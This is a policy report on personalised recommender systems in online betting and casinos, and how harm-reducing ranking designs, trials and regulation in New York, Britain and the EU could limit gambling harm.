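In a seven-day randomised test in two parts of the app, the measure of satisfied answers rose 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other, and the measure of dissatisfied answers fell 0.7% and 1.1% respectively. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

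On a video app, this looks like a good result. In a casino, the same combination could mean that people enjoyed each game but played for longer than they could afford, because the survey question covers only the item on the screen. Li and colleagues also treat the survey's agreement with behaviour as evidence that the survey is valid. That is reasonable for videos, but a survey meant to detect regretted betting should sometimes disagree with behaviour. A betting app could ask customers a week later whether they wish they had bet less.

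*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) proposes a correction for bias in satisfaction data and reports that adding it to Kuaishou's method improved every measure. But its measures of satisfaction include watch time and time spent in the app, which cannot distinguish a satisfied user from one who finds it hard to stop.

Two studies of social media let people say what they wanted to see. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds to suit themselves. Their feeds resembled the engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. This is strong evidence that engagement and stated preferences can conflict, but it doesn't show that people would have been happier with the feeds they arranged.

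*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) gives users sliders, from −1 to 1, to set how much of each value, such as humility, they want in their feed. A casino could offer a similar slider for fast games such as slots. However, the system only re-sorts posts that the platform's engagement algorithm has already selected. If a casino's initial selection contained only slots, turning the slider down would only reorder them.

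Other systems wait to see what people do later. At the audio company Spotify, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, rank podcasts that are new to the listener by

score = P(listener tries the show) × expected days of listening over the next 60 days

A show released last week has no 60-day record, so the system learns from older shows how the first days of listening predict the rest. It updates its estimate for the new show every day. In a two-month test on hundreds of millions of users, each recommendation led on average to 7% more days of listening over the following 60 days than when the system waited for full records. For recently released shows, the gain was more than 50%. Spotify has since adopted a version of the method for all its users.

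In a casino, the same formula would promote the games that people return to on the most days, so it could be worse for bettors than ranking by clicks. But the method also works for other delayed outcomes. An operator could replace listening days with whether customers say, 60 days later, that they regret their betting, and use cancelled withdrawals and repeated deposits as the early signals. The choice of signals would matter a great deal, because in simulations with Spotify's data, an algorithm that learned only from whether listeners returned the next day kept choosing poorly, even after many rounds.

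Besbes and Kanoria (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, are more optimistic about reconciling engagement with welfare. In their theoretical model, optimising for engagement can greatly reduce users' utility, but a patient platform that starts by showing a mix of popular and niche items can achieve close to the best possible engagement and utility. Because the platform still infers what people like from what they choose, this approach can help someone who hasn't yet found the right film, but not someone who keeps choosing a game they regret.

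### Five designs

*A welfare-based objective* replaces revenue with an estimate of what the customer gains. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item an "enrichment" value, for what the user really gets from it, and a "temptation" value, for its immediate appeal. People choose according to a weighted average of the two, and can always do something outside the app instead. The recommender shows the item with the highest

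expected welfare = P(chosen) × enrichment of item + (1 − P(chosen)) × enrichment of alternative

Suppose it is late at night and a customer gives enrichment a quarter of the weight and temptation three-quarters:

| Option (invented figures) | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot game | 2 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Sleep | 6 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Pre-match bet | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

If the app shows the slot, the customer plays it and gains 2. If it shows only the pre-match bet, the customer goes to bed and gains 6. Adding the slot therefore makes the customer worse off, whereas in standard models an extra option can do no harm because people can ignore it. Anwar and colleagues use online gambling as an example of a tempting alternative, and a video site might distract someone from it with an entertaining science programme.

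In simulations, their recommender beat rankings based on clicks or ratings. One simulation was built from real film ratings, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks even there, and the simulated users behaved as the model assumes. The method also requires information about how good the customer's alternatives are, which a betting app would have to get by asking the customer.

*A harm penalty* keeps revenue in the objective and subtracts an amount for expected harm:

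score = *R* − λ*H*

Here *R* is expected revenue, *H* is expected harm and λ is the weight given to each unit of harm. The harm term would be easy to add to many systems. For example, the shopping recommender built by Zou and colleagues already adds up several measures with different weights, and harm could be another, with a negative weight.

The measure of harm has to capture something that revenue doesn't, such as the number of bets. A customer's expected loss is the same as the operator's expected revenue, *R*, so using it as the measure makes each product's score (1 − λ) × *R*. The products stay in the same order if λ is below 1, and the order reverses if λ is above 1. Multiplying the penalty by the customer's risk score doesn't solve this, because the risk score is the same for every product on the screen.

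*A hard constraint* sets a limit that extra revenue cannot outweigh. If *xᵢ* is the share of displays given to product *i*, the recommender solves:

maximise Σ *xᵢRᵢ* subject to Σ *xᵢHᵢ* ≤ *B*

where *B* is the most harm allowed per display on average. An operator can also apply a limit to each customer, product or visit.

An operator could *remove risky items from the list of candidates before ranking*, so the ranking model never scores them. It could do this for everyone or only for some customers. Greo Evidence Insights suggests temporarily restricting access to high-stakes games when someone's behaviour looks risky.

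*No personalisation* means showing every customer the same list. A stricter version would remove recommendations altogether, so customers would have to search for what they wanted. Gainsbury and colleagues suggest making people click through separate pages to reach different games or bets, which gives them time to reconsider.

### The four-product menu again

The table shows the original menu's scores recalculated under several of these designs, with the expected number of bets as the measure of harm. The calculation holds constant how often customers open each product.

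| Product | Revenue only | Penalty of £0.01 per bet | Penalty of £0.40 per bet | Cap of 10 bets per visit | Fast products removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket | £0.30 | £0.30 | £0.18 | £0.30 | £0.30 |
| Pre-match bet | £0.40 | £0.39 | £0.08 | £0.40 | £0.40 |
| Micro-bets | £3.20 | £3.12 | £0.00 | £0.80 | – |
| Slot game | £3.60 | £2.70 | −£32.40 | £0.06 | – |

A penalty of one penny is enough to rank micro-bets above the slot. The expected number of bets per display for the top product then falls by 91%, from 90 to 8, but the customer's expected loss falls by only 11%, from £3.60 to £3.20. An operator that reported only the drop in bets would seem to have made its app much safer.

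Micro-bets then rank first until the penalty reaches about 38p, because each one earns the operator 40p. At a penalty of 40p they are worth nothing to the operator, and the lottery ticket ranks first. But this ranking is sensitive to stake size. If the average micro-bet doubled from £5 to £10, micro-bets would rank first again with a score of £3.20, even though larger stakes make them more dangerous. A limit on the number of bets would not loosen as stakes rose.

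With a cap of 10 bets per visit and no penalty, micro-bets still rank first, at £0.80 per display. The cap would have to be below five for the pre-match bet to rank first. The one-penny penalty also leaves micro-bets first, but the 10-bet cap protects customers more, reducing the theoretical loss per visit from £16 to £4 on micro-bets and from £24 to £0.40 on the slot.

A limit on the average number of bets can still let some customers bet more than the limit. If the limit is four bets per display, the recommender earns the most by showing micro-bets 48% of the time and the lottery ticket the rest of the time. It could comply by showing micro-bets to the same 48% of customers on every visit. Applying the limit to each product separately would rule out both fast products.

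With the fast products removed, the recommender ranks the pre-match bet first and the lottery ticket second. Both have a theoretical loss of £1 per visit, so ranking them in the wrong order hardly matters.

Without personalisation, the result depends on who chooses the list. If the operator orders it by average revenue, everyone sees the slot first, including people whose personalised menu would have started with something slower. Ordering it by clicks puts the pre-match bet first, but Gainsbury and colleagues advise against displaying the most popular bets because this encourages people to copy others.

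A less relevant list would probably reduce betting overall. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) found in an experiment at Netflix that better recommendations increased both total viewing and the share of viewing that came from recommendations. People may respond differently to bets than to films, but the result is a reason to expect personalisation to increase use.

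The table has no column for a welfare-based objective because the menu doesn't include data on how much customers enjoy each product. Real operators mostly lack this information too.

### How each design could fail

Operators, customers and suppliers can get around rules meant to reduce betting. Suppose an operator must pay a one-penny penalty for each bet, and lets slot players buy ten spins at a time for £10. If the operator counts each bundle as one bet, the slot's expected bets per display fall from 90 to 9 and its score rises to £3.51. The slot then ranks first again, though players stake just as much money. Customers can get around a cap on each visit by starting another visit, so a daily cap would be safer. If a rule removes games with less than five seconds between spins, suppliers can make games that take 5.1 seconds.

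A welfare-based objective can have the same problem. An operator that surveyed customers only after they won would get misleadingly high satisfaction ratings. Surveys should go to a random sample of customers at times the operator doesn't choose.

The choice of measure can also hide the problem. iGaming Capital reports that Future Anthem, a company that sells AI to casinos, analysed 36 million sessions and found no significant link between signs of harm and a game's volatility, return to player or frequency of wins. If that finding holds, a penalty based on those three features would do little. But the company identified harm with its own models, and the three features do not include speed or maximum stake, which experimental evidence suggests affect gambling.

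Britain already has a hard constraint, but operators partly define when it applies. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023) tells them to stop marketing and new bonuses for customers with strong indicators of harm, "as defined within the licensee's processes". If an operator defines those indicators narrowly, the constraint will apply to fewer customers.

*Errors in risk scores.* A design that protects only high-risk customers fails whenever the harm model misses one of them. Suppose the penalty per bet is £1 multiplied by the customer's estimated probability of having a gambling problem. A customer with a score of 0.5 has a penalty of 50p and sees the lottery ticket first. If the model wrongly scores the same customer at 0.1, the penalty is 10p and they see micro-bets first. The logistic regression that Auer and Griffiths tested missed about half of problem gamblers,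 so such errors would be common.

Risk scores can also lead to restrictions on people who have no gambling problem. When an operator acts automatically on strong indicators of harm, the Gambling Commission requires it to review each customer's case manually and let the customer contest the decision. Rules that apply to products don't need risk scores. Removing fast games from everyone's recommendations only slightly inconveniences people who enjoy them safely, since they can still search for them.

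Constraining a recommender can move the harm elsewhere. If an operator hides slots because they are fast, some customers will switch to slower games such as live blackjack, on which the average player loses more per hour. Others will open an account with a rival. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) studies a recommender that never shows harmful content, while users can still find it elsewhere. The recommender can change users' tastes so that they become more likely to seek out the harmful content, and simple attempts to prevent this can fail badly. In gambling, repeated recommendations of football bets might interest a customer in micro-bets, which they then place on another app.

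Replacing the slot with the pre-match bet at the top of the menu cuts expected revenue per display by 89%. The real loss would be smaller because some customers would search for the slot, but the operator would still have an obvious incentive to weaken the protection. A penalty is especially vulnerable because it depends on one number that nobody outside the company can see. A team could cut it from 40p to 20p after a bad quarter, and micro-bets would return to the top of the menu. If the operator tested different penalties and chose the one that earned the most over the following month, it would probably end up with no penalty.

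Removal is much easier to check, because an inspector can open the app with a test account and see whether a slot appears among the recommendations. The most practical design is therefore probably for an operator to remove the fastest products from everyone's recommendations, set a daily cap that customers cannot avoid by starting a new visit, and use surveys to rank what remains. The welfare estimates would be rough, but the operator would use them only to rank products on which a mistake does less harm.

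### Has an operator tried it?

No betting or casino operator appears to have publicly described a recommender that ranks products lower because of expected harm. Some may use one without disclosing it, although they would have good reason to advertise it.

The closest example is from LeoVegas, an online casino company. iGaming Capital reports that it planned to show safer gambling messages in a "premium space" that normally displays new games and campaigns. The messages depend on the customer's risk profile and past behaviour, and become more urgent as risk rises. A high-risk customer can therefore see a message in place of an advertisement for a game, but iGaming Capital doesn't say that the games below the message change too.

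Bournemouth University's *Enabling safer online gambling policy briefing* reports that regular online gamblers are open to operators using their data to send them personalised safer gambling messages. It also reports that operators' safer gambling staff support using marketing techniques to deliver these messages.

Betsson, another operator, bought both a risk-scoring system and a personalisation product from Future Anthem. According to Gaming Intelligence, the risk scores work alongside Betsson's own prediction model. Betsson has the two components needed for a harm penalty, but there is no indication that the risk scores affect the ranking.

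*Explainable and Interpretable Forecasts on Non-Smooth Multivariate Time Series for Responsible Gameplay* (2025) describes a model that forecasts risky play on a gaming platform and identifies which behaviour to address. In one case, the model identified a player's failed attempts to add money, and the platform cut the player's deposit limit by 20%. One player's later behaviour isn't enough to tell whether this worked, and the intervention didn't change what the platform recommended.

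### How to test a safer recommender

*AI Personalization and Its Influence on Online Gamblers’ Behavior* shows how little researchers can learn from betting records alone. It found that the average stake per session fell between 2016 and 2021 and suggests that changes in algorithms may have contributed. But it had no information about what the platforms' algorithms did, and it calls any role for AI "purely inferential". An operator could run a trial to test whether changing its algorithm affects how much people stake.

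The operator would randomly assign customers to four groups for a year:

| Group | What customers see |
|---|---|
| Current system | The usual personalised ranking |
| Penalty | The usual ranking with a fixed penalty per expected bet |
| Removal | A personalised ranking without the fastest products |
| Holdout | The same fixed list for everyone, chosen before the trial |

Everyone could still search for any game, so differences between the groups would come from the recommendations, not from which games were available. The holdout's list should not be sorted by revenue, or the trial would compare two ways of promoting slots. Each group's recommender should learn only from that group's customers, so that clicks on slots in the first group don't influence what the others see.

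A short test of a protective measure could be badly misleading. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised field experiment in which a platform's campaign to promote a social good backfired by making the platform more engaging. The rise in engagement outlasted the campaign. The evidence suggests that the recommender learned from people's responses to the campaign and changed what it showed them. A betting app's safer gambling messages could have a similar effect if the software treated a response at midnight as a sign that midnight was a good time to send offers. Researchers would therefore need to keep measuring behaviour after any message or change had lost its novelty.

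The main outcome should be the change in each customer's PGSI score over the year. Every three months, customers in a random sample would also report whether they regretted their betting, whether they had enjoyed it and how much they had lost across all operators. Enjoyment matters because a design that prevents a little harm by making betting dull for everyone may not be worth it.

If changes in PGSI scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, about 3,500 completed surveys per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points. A difference that small could mean that 2% of customers got worse by 10 points and nobody else changed, so the researchers should also report how many people had large increases. Detecting a difference in that number would take a larger sample.

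They would also have to follow up people who stopped using the app. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the most engaged users can be the ones about to quit, so leaving them out of the survey would make the app look better than it was. A departure, which an operator would normally count as a failure, might mean that someone had stopped gambling, moved to a rival or run out of money, and only a survey could distinguish these.

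British operators have taken part in simpler trials. GambleAware, a charity, worked with Sky Betting and Gaming and bet365 on two randomised trials of messages encouraging customers identified as at risk to use tools for controlling their gambling. The wider project matched customers' PGSI scores to their betting records. Operators can therefore already do much of what this trial would require, though encouraging people to use a tool reduces revenue less than moving slots down the lobby.

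Independent researchers should choose the outcomes before the trial begins and analyse the data themselves. *Gambling harm prevention and harm reduction in online environments* argues that without regulators and independent researchers, tools meant to protect gamblers could become "dark nudges" that manipulate them. The researchers would need betting records, a log of what each customer saw, the risk scores and a record of every change to the penalty.

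*The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (2025) proposes standard datasets, tasks and measures for risk-scoring models so that outsiders can compare different companies' models. Such benchmarks could show whether an operator's model was unusually poor at finding people with gambling problems, but not whether the operator's recommender was causing those problems.

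If one of the safer designs worked, the operator should introduce it to most bettors but keep a small random group on the fixed list. The protection could weaken over time, because new games would change what the recommender learned and managers might reduce the penalty. A growing gap in PGSI scores between the two groups would show that this had happened, even if the operator's own measure of harm hadn't changed.

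## Legal limits on personalised betting

An operator that builds a harm penalty into its recommender can reduce the penalty after a bad quarter, but it can't remove a legal limit. Lawmakers can restrict personalisation itself, the data it uses, the promotions it targets or the products it ranks. The choice of what to restrict matters because operators can often replace a banned method with a legal one that has much the same effect.

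| What the rule restricts | Example | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | New York: no AI-tailored promotions or suggested bets | Proposed |
| Use of data | Illinois: no collecting data to predict how someone will gamble | Stalled in 2025 |
| Use of data | Britain and the EU: a right to stop profiling for direct marketing | In force |
| Promotions | Britain: separate consent for each type of gambling, and limits on bonus conditions | In force |
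| Products | Britain: limits on the speed and stakes of online slots | In force |

### New York's proposed ban on AI-tailored offers

The New York State Gaming Commission published a draft rule in March 2026, after Governor Kathy Hochul told it to strengthen safeguards. According to Gaming Intelligence, the draft would ban licensees and franchisees from using AI to offer a customer personalised promotions, suggested wagers or suggested wager amounts. Legal Sports Report's *New York Sports Betting Regulator Proposes Using Biometrics For All Bets* says the ban would cover land-based casinos and horse-racing operators as well as sportsbooks. Operators could still use AI to look for signs of problem gambling. The commission took comments on the draft from 30 March to 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Gaming Commission closes consultation on regulation on responsible gaming practices*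 (2026).

The Commission formally proposed the rule on 9 October. Pearson describes it as a bar on using AI "to customize bonuses or wagers". Tupikova reports in *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers* (2026) that it still covers every gambling licensee in the state. New York agencies must normally allow at least 60 days for comments on a formal proposal, so the Commission could not adopt the rule through the ordinary process before 8 December.

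An earlier bill does not clearly leave sportsbooks free to use AI to detect harm. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the racing, pari-mutuel wagering and breeding law* (2025) would stop mobile sportsbooks from "using artificial intelligence to track a bettor's gambling habits" and creating individualised promotions from those habits. A court could read this as a ban only on promotions that rely on AI tracking, or as a ban on the tracking itself, which would make models that detect harm illegal. The bill also doesn't define artificial intelligence.

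### What the New York rule would reach

The table applies the reported wording to several practices. The answers could change with the definitions in the final text.

| Practice | Would the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| A trained model chooses which customers get a free bet | Yes |
| A trained model suggests a bet or fills in the stake | Yes |
| Staff send a free bet to everyone who hasn't bet for 14 days | Probably not |
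| A trained model orders the list of bets differently for each customer | Unclear |
| A social network's software chooses who sees an operator's advert | Unclear |
| Every customer gets the same offer, written by AI | Probably not |
| A trained model looks for signs of problem gambling | No |

A rule that staff write by hand can target many of the same customers as an AI model, though most people would not call the rule "AI". Take the earlier example of 1,000 customers, 50 of whom would each lose £60 more if they received a £10 bonus, while the rest would each lose £5 more. A perfect model sends the bonus only to the 50 and earns the operator £2,500 after costs. Suppose that a handwritten rule, such as "everyone who made five deposits last week", picks 100 customers, including 30 of the 50. Their losses rise by £2,150 and the bonuses cost £1,000, so the operator gains £1,150. That is nearly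 half of what the perfect model earns, and 60% of the most responsive customers still get the bonus.

An operator could also use a model to find the most profitable handwritten rule and have staff apply it. The Commission could close this gap by restricting any promotion whose recipients or terms depend on a person's betting record, whatever method the operator uses to choose them. *N.Y. Rac. Pari-Mut. Wag. & Breed. Law § 1363* (2024) already counts promotions as advertisements and separately defines a "direct advertisement" as one sent to specific individuals, whatever technology is used. A rule based on that category would need an exception so that operators could still withhold offers from customers who show signs of harm.

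The order of products on the screen is harder to classify. Putting a micro-bet at the top of a customer's screen effectively suggests that bet, but an operator could argue that it is only displaying a list. The argument would be stronger for a casino lobby, where a tile opens a game without proposing a particular wager. New York doesn't license online casinos, so for now the question mostly concerns sportsbook pages. It would matter much more if the state legalised online casinos under the same wording.

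Even a ban that clearly covered ranking would let operators optimise their recommendations for revenue. They could still promote fast products to all customers, as long as they didn't match products to individuals.

### Objections to the New York rules

Campaigners think the state is doing too little. Pearson reports that a leading advocate called the October proposals "nothing more" than "the appearance of reform". *New York Wants Sportsbooks To Pursue You More Sustainably* criticises the companion rule on warning signs because its deposit thresholds apply to each sportsbook separately, so a customer can avoid them by switching apps. The state could also make operators record why they did not consider a customer at risk and keep those records for seven years. The records could help an investigator, but only after the customer had lost the money.

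New York takes 51% of sportsbooks' revenue in tax, according to the same critique. New Yorkers had bet more than $85 billion by phone by February 2026. If operators kept about 9% of that, the state's share would be roughly $3.9 billion. For every $100 of losses a rule prevents, the state loses $51 in tax, so it has a financial reason to prefer weak rules. That is a good reason to let someone outside the state government evaluate the results, though it doesn't show that tax revenue influenced the draft.

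The industry's best objection is that New York would forbid betting companies from doing what supermarkets and streaming services do every day. DraftKings defends its own promotions on the same grounds, that other companies use the same tools. A ban could also make marketing less selective, because an operator that can't choose who gets a notification may send it to everyone, including people trying to quit. A cap on the number of notifications would deal with that better than a ban on AI.

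Campaign for Accountability's *Advocating for Addiction* (2025) accuses the gambling industry of a "two-faced effort" to kill consumer protections. Brian O'Dwyer, chair of the New York State Gaming Commission, has put sportsbooks "on notice" that if they don't address gambling addiction, the Commission will, and that "they may not like the solution". His warning is credible because the Commission controls what sportsbooks can sell in New York. In many other states, operators publish their own menus within limits set by law, but Mondaq's *New York State Gaming Commission Implores Leagues to Seek Restriction* explains that New York's regulator itself lists the approved sports, leagues and types of wager. It can also prohibit wagers it considers contrary to public policy. The Commission could probably use these powers to remove micro-bets from every app without deciding what counts as AI.

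State lawmakers have proposed blunter limits. One bill, according to the trade news site InGame, would cap a customer's bets at $5,000 a day with each sportsbook, limit deposits to five a day and ban operators from advertising between 8am and 10pm. Bettors in Brown and colleagues' experiment lost 7.5 cents per dollar, and at that rate someone who reached the cap would lose $375 a day on average. The bill would restrain the heaviest bettors but do almost nothing to protect ordinary customers, especially since the cap would apply separately to each app.

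### Other American bills, reviews and a lawsuit

The SAFE Bet Act, a federal bill, would go further than New York's rule. According to *Sports Betting And Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a legislation tracker on the campaign site GamblingHarm.org, the bill would prohibit sportsbooks from using AI to track individual bettors, generate personalised promotions or create betting products. It would also require affordability checks and deposit limits. Representative Paul Tonko and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2024, and it was pending with unclear prospects in late 2025. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

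Similar bills in Illinois and Oklahoma stalled in 2025. One Illinois bill restricts the purpose of data collection instead of the technology. It would bar betting apps from collecting data with the intent to predict how a customer will gamble "in a particular gambling or betting scenario". This would cover a recommender whether it used a neural network or a handwritten rule, because both are meant to predict the customer's response. But it might also cover FanDuel's Real-Time Check-In, which protects customers by projecting what they would normally deposit. A law on data therefore needs an exception for protecting customers, just as a law on AI does.

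A New York Senate bill, S5537, would ban push notifications and texts from betting apps. An inspector could check compliance with a test phone, without access to the operator's recommender model. The ban would stop a push or text offer from reaching someone two weeks into an attempt to quit, however the operator chose the recipient. It would not restrict what customers see after they open the app.

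States that regulate AI may also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order intended to block state AI laws. According to Kristen Gonzalez, the state senator who sponsors S5537, the order threatens states' federal funding and creates a Justice Department task force to challenge their laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the courts would have to decide whether the laws stand. States could reduce the legal risk by regulating promotions and products, as they have long done, instead of AI.

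Regulators elsewhere are still finding out what operators do. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission ordered a survey of every licensed sportsbook and told its staff to question DraftKings about the New York Times investigation, Tupikova reports. Jordan Maynard, the commission's chair, had argued in June 2025 that technology used to target bettors could also "promote healthy behaviors". Nearly all operators use AI, so asking whether they do would reveal little. The commission would learn more by asking what each model maximises, which records it uses and whether a high risk score changes what the customer sees.

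ReadWrite's *DraftKings Louisiana License Extension* (2026) reports that Louisiana regulators extended DraftKings' licence only until 19 February while they examine its AI practices and issues involving its shareholders. The short extension gives the company a strong reason to answer their questions, because they can withhold a longer one. Maine's regulator has less leverage, since the state has no rule on AI in gambling and its draft code for online casinos wouldn't add one. The regulator says it is monitoring the use of AI "locally and nationally", according to Tupikova's *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling* (2026), which also reports the gap in the state's rules.

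DraftKings also faces a proposed class action in Boston alleging that it used AI to target gamblers with promotions, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI Gambling Promotions Lawsuit* (2026). The company denies wrongdoing. The plaintiffs could sue on behalf of everyone affected only if a court allowed it.

The plaintiffs may also find it hard to show how much the promotions cost them, since many would have lost money even without a bonus. DraftKings may have the evidence to settle this if it tested its model by withholding offers from a random group of customers. Such tests are standard in marketing, so the plaintiffs' lawyers have good reason to ask for the results.

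### British rules on products and promotions

Britain already restricts many product features that researchers have linked to heavier gambling. Since October 2021, the Gambling Commission has required online slots to take at least 2.5 seconds per spin and has banned auto-play on them. Slots also can't use celebratory effects for a payout no larger than the stake, so they can't play cheerful sounds after losses disguised as wins. Operators can't let customers cancel withdrawals. In 2025 the government added a maximum stake on online slots of £5 per spin, or £2 for customers aged 18 to 24.

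The limits still allow large losses. At 2.5 seconds a spin, a customer can make 1,440 spins in an hour. On a slot with a house edge of 4%, the expected loss is £288 an hour at £5 a spin and £115.20 at £2. But online slots had no legal maximum stake before, so the new limit gives the most protection to the small number of people who were betting far more than £5 a spin.

These limits would make no difference to the slot on the invented menu, which has an average stake of £1 and 600 spins per visit. Under the speed limit, those spins would take at least 25 minutes, so a typical visit could stay the same, and a recommender that maximised revenue would still rank the slot first. To change the order, the government would have to set much stricter limits or regulate the ranking directly, which none of these rules does.

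The Gambling Commission's own assessment of the 2021 changes found no sign that customers had compensated for slower spins by staking more, but the rules applied to every licensed operator at once, so there was no control group. The research on small slowdowns suggests that the speed limit alone probably had a modest effect. The Swedish test provides better support for the auto-play ban. Introducing the rules at some operators six months before others would have produced stronger evidence with few drawbacks.

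Since May 2025, Britain has also required operators to let customers choose which types of gambling they receive marketing about and through which channels, such as email or text. A customer can accept emails about sports betting but refuse those about the casino, which limits an operator's ability to move football bettors on to slots. The rule covers direct marketing but not the layout of the app, so an operator can still steer these customers to the casino with a tile beside the betslip.

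In January 2026 the Commission banned bonuses that require customers to use more than one type of gambling. It also capped wagering requirements, which make customers stake a multiple of a bonus before they can withdraw it, at ten times the bonus. A customer with a £10 bonus now has to stake at most £100. On a slot with a 4% house edge, the theoretical loss is £4, less than the bonus. With a requirement of 50 times, the customer would have to stake £500, for a theoretical loss of £20. The cap therefore makes a bonus more likely to be worth its face value and gives customers less reason to keep betting.

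None of this prevents an operator from using an uplift model to choose who gets the bonus. The main exception is the ban on new bonuses for customers who show strong indicators of harm, though operators partly define those indicators.

### Can a problem gambler consent to profiling?

British data protection law has gone further towards restricting personalisation. In January 2025 the High Court in London ruled in favour of a recovering gambler, identified only as RTM, who had sued Bonne Terre, the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming. He argued that it had unlawfully collected his data through cookies, profiled him and sent him marketing that fed his gambling problem.

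The company relied partly on RTM's consent. Under data protection law, consent must be freely given, specific and informed. The judge accepted that RTM had outwardly agreed, but found that his gambling problem had impaired his control so badly that his consent did not meet the legal standard. The use of cookies for marketing, the profiling that depended on them and the direct marketing were therefore unlawful. This was a first-instance ruling, so a Court of Appeal decision would take precedence over it.

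The reasoning creates a difficult problem for operators, because two customers can click the same button and only one of them gives valid consent. A harm model could help an operator decide whom not to profile. In the earlier example of 1,000 customers, 30 had a gambling problem and the model flagged 24 of them. If the operator stopped profiling everyone the model flagged, it would still profile the other six, any of whom might have a case like RTM's. The judge looked closely at one man's circumstances, so not every problem gambler would have such a case. Still, the ruling gives operators a reason to prefer marketing that doesn't depend on a detailed profile.

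It also shows the limits of litigation as protection. RTM had to recognise his problem, obtain his records and sue years after the harm. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, separately reprimanded the company in 2024 for sharing visitors' data with advertising firms before they could accept or reject cookies. It did not fine the company and found no evidence that the company had deliberately misused the data to target vulnerable gamblers.

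People in Britain and the EU have an absolute right to object to direct marketing, including any profiling for that purpose. An operator that receives an objection has to stop both. But the right protects only those who use it, and an operator could argue that personalising the order of games in its online casino lobby is part of the service, not direct marketing.

### Does EU law cover betting offers?

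Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI, including systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". This ban applies when the system's objective or effect is to distort the person's behaviour significantly, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The operator doesn't have to intend this.

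A model might send free bets to customers who respond strongly to them, including one who is deep in debt and chasing losses. The debt could count as an economic situation under the Act, and a severe gambling disorder might qualify as a disability, although the Act doesn't mention gambling problems. Losing the rent money would be significant harm. A regulator would still have to show that the model exploited the vulnerability and changed the customer's behaviour. The operator's uplift test could supply some of the evidence.

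An ordinary lobby recommender is much less likely to break the ban. Overoptimism about parlays affects people who have none of the vulnerabilities the Act lists. Under the Act's introductory text, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are also not in themselves harmful manipulation. The ban therefore probably covers some of the worst betting offers but not most personalisation.

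The Act is clearer than New York's proposal about whether it covers rules written by people. Its introductory text excludes systems that only carry out such rules, so an operator that replaced its model with a simple, hand-defined customer segment would generally escape the ban. The EU's Digital Services Act regulates recommender systems, but mainly on platforms that carry other people's content, so a casino that ranks the games it offers would probably fall outside those rules.

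The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalisation. Rules on betting apps would fit better there, since regulators wouldn't have to prove that an app used AI in a way that warranted a ban. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on the text, which usually takes more than a year, so bettors are unlikely to benefit before 2028. The member states also regulate gambling separately, and a general consumer law may leave much of the detail to them.

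### Will bettors move to unlicensed sites?

The industry argues that strict rules drive customers to unlicensed sites, which don't check ages, honour self-exclusion or contribute taxes. Governor Hochul said when she announced New York's draft that only legal, regulated gambling has such safeguards. A rule that moved most heavy bettors offshore could leave them worse off even as losses at licensed operators fell.

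Some Australians did place micro-bets offshore, but the survey that found them doesn't show how many others never placed a micro-bet because their usual app didn't offer one.

In October 2024 the Netherlands tightened its deposit rules, requiring operators to check whether customers could afford to deposit more than €700 a month, or €300 if they were under 25. The Dutch regulator's 2025 estimates of how much online gambling stayed on licensed sites differed greatly depending on whether it counted gamblers or losses. About nine in ten online gamblers stayed with licensed sites, but those sites received only about half of the money people lost. On these figures, the average user of unlicensed sites lost about nine times as much on them as the average customer of licensed sites lost on licensed ones.

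Both figures matter because the rules are mainly meant to protect heavy losers. But the figures don't show that the deposit rules caused the split. Unlicensed sites already had many Dutch customers, and estimates of their revenue are uncertain because they don't report it. To measure the effect of the rules, researchers would need to track the same people's bank payments to every gambling site before and after the change.

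A rule can also do some good even if part of the gambling moves to unlicensed sites. Suppose a stake limit cuts a customer's losses at a licensed casino by £100 a month, but the customer loses an extra £30 at an unlicensed one. Total losses still fall by £70. Whether the customer is better off depends on how much more dangerous it is to lose the £30 on a site with no safeguards. The argument from displacement is strongest if most of the £100 moves, and that claim needs evidence.

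The risk that customers will move to unlicensed sites also differs between the four types of rule. A low stake limit stops people from betting as much as they want, so some will look for another site. A ban on personalised bonuses mostly removes offers that customers didn't know were coming. Someone who isn't sent a free bet while taking a break has little reason to look for an offshore casino. Regular bonus hunters might, since unlicensed sites can offer whatever they like, but these customers are already looking for such sites.

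Customers in the United States can avoid a state's rules without going offshore, by crossing into a neighbouring state or using prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcome of events, including sports. *New York Wants Sportsbooks To Pursue You More Sustainably* argues that New York should regulate prediction markets like other gambling platforms. Otherwise, a sports fan who reached a limit in a betting app could place much the same bet in another app within minutes. To find out whether the new rules worked, the state would have to track spending on those markets as well as at its licensed sportsbooks.
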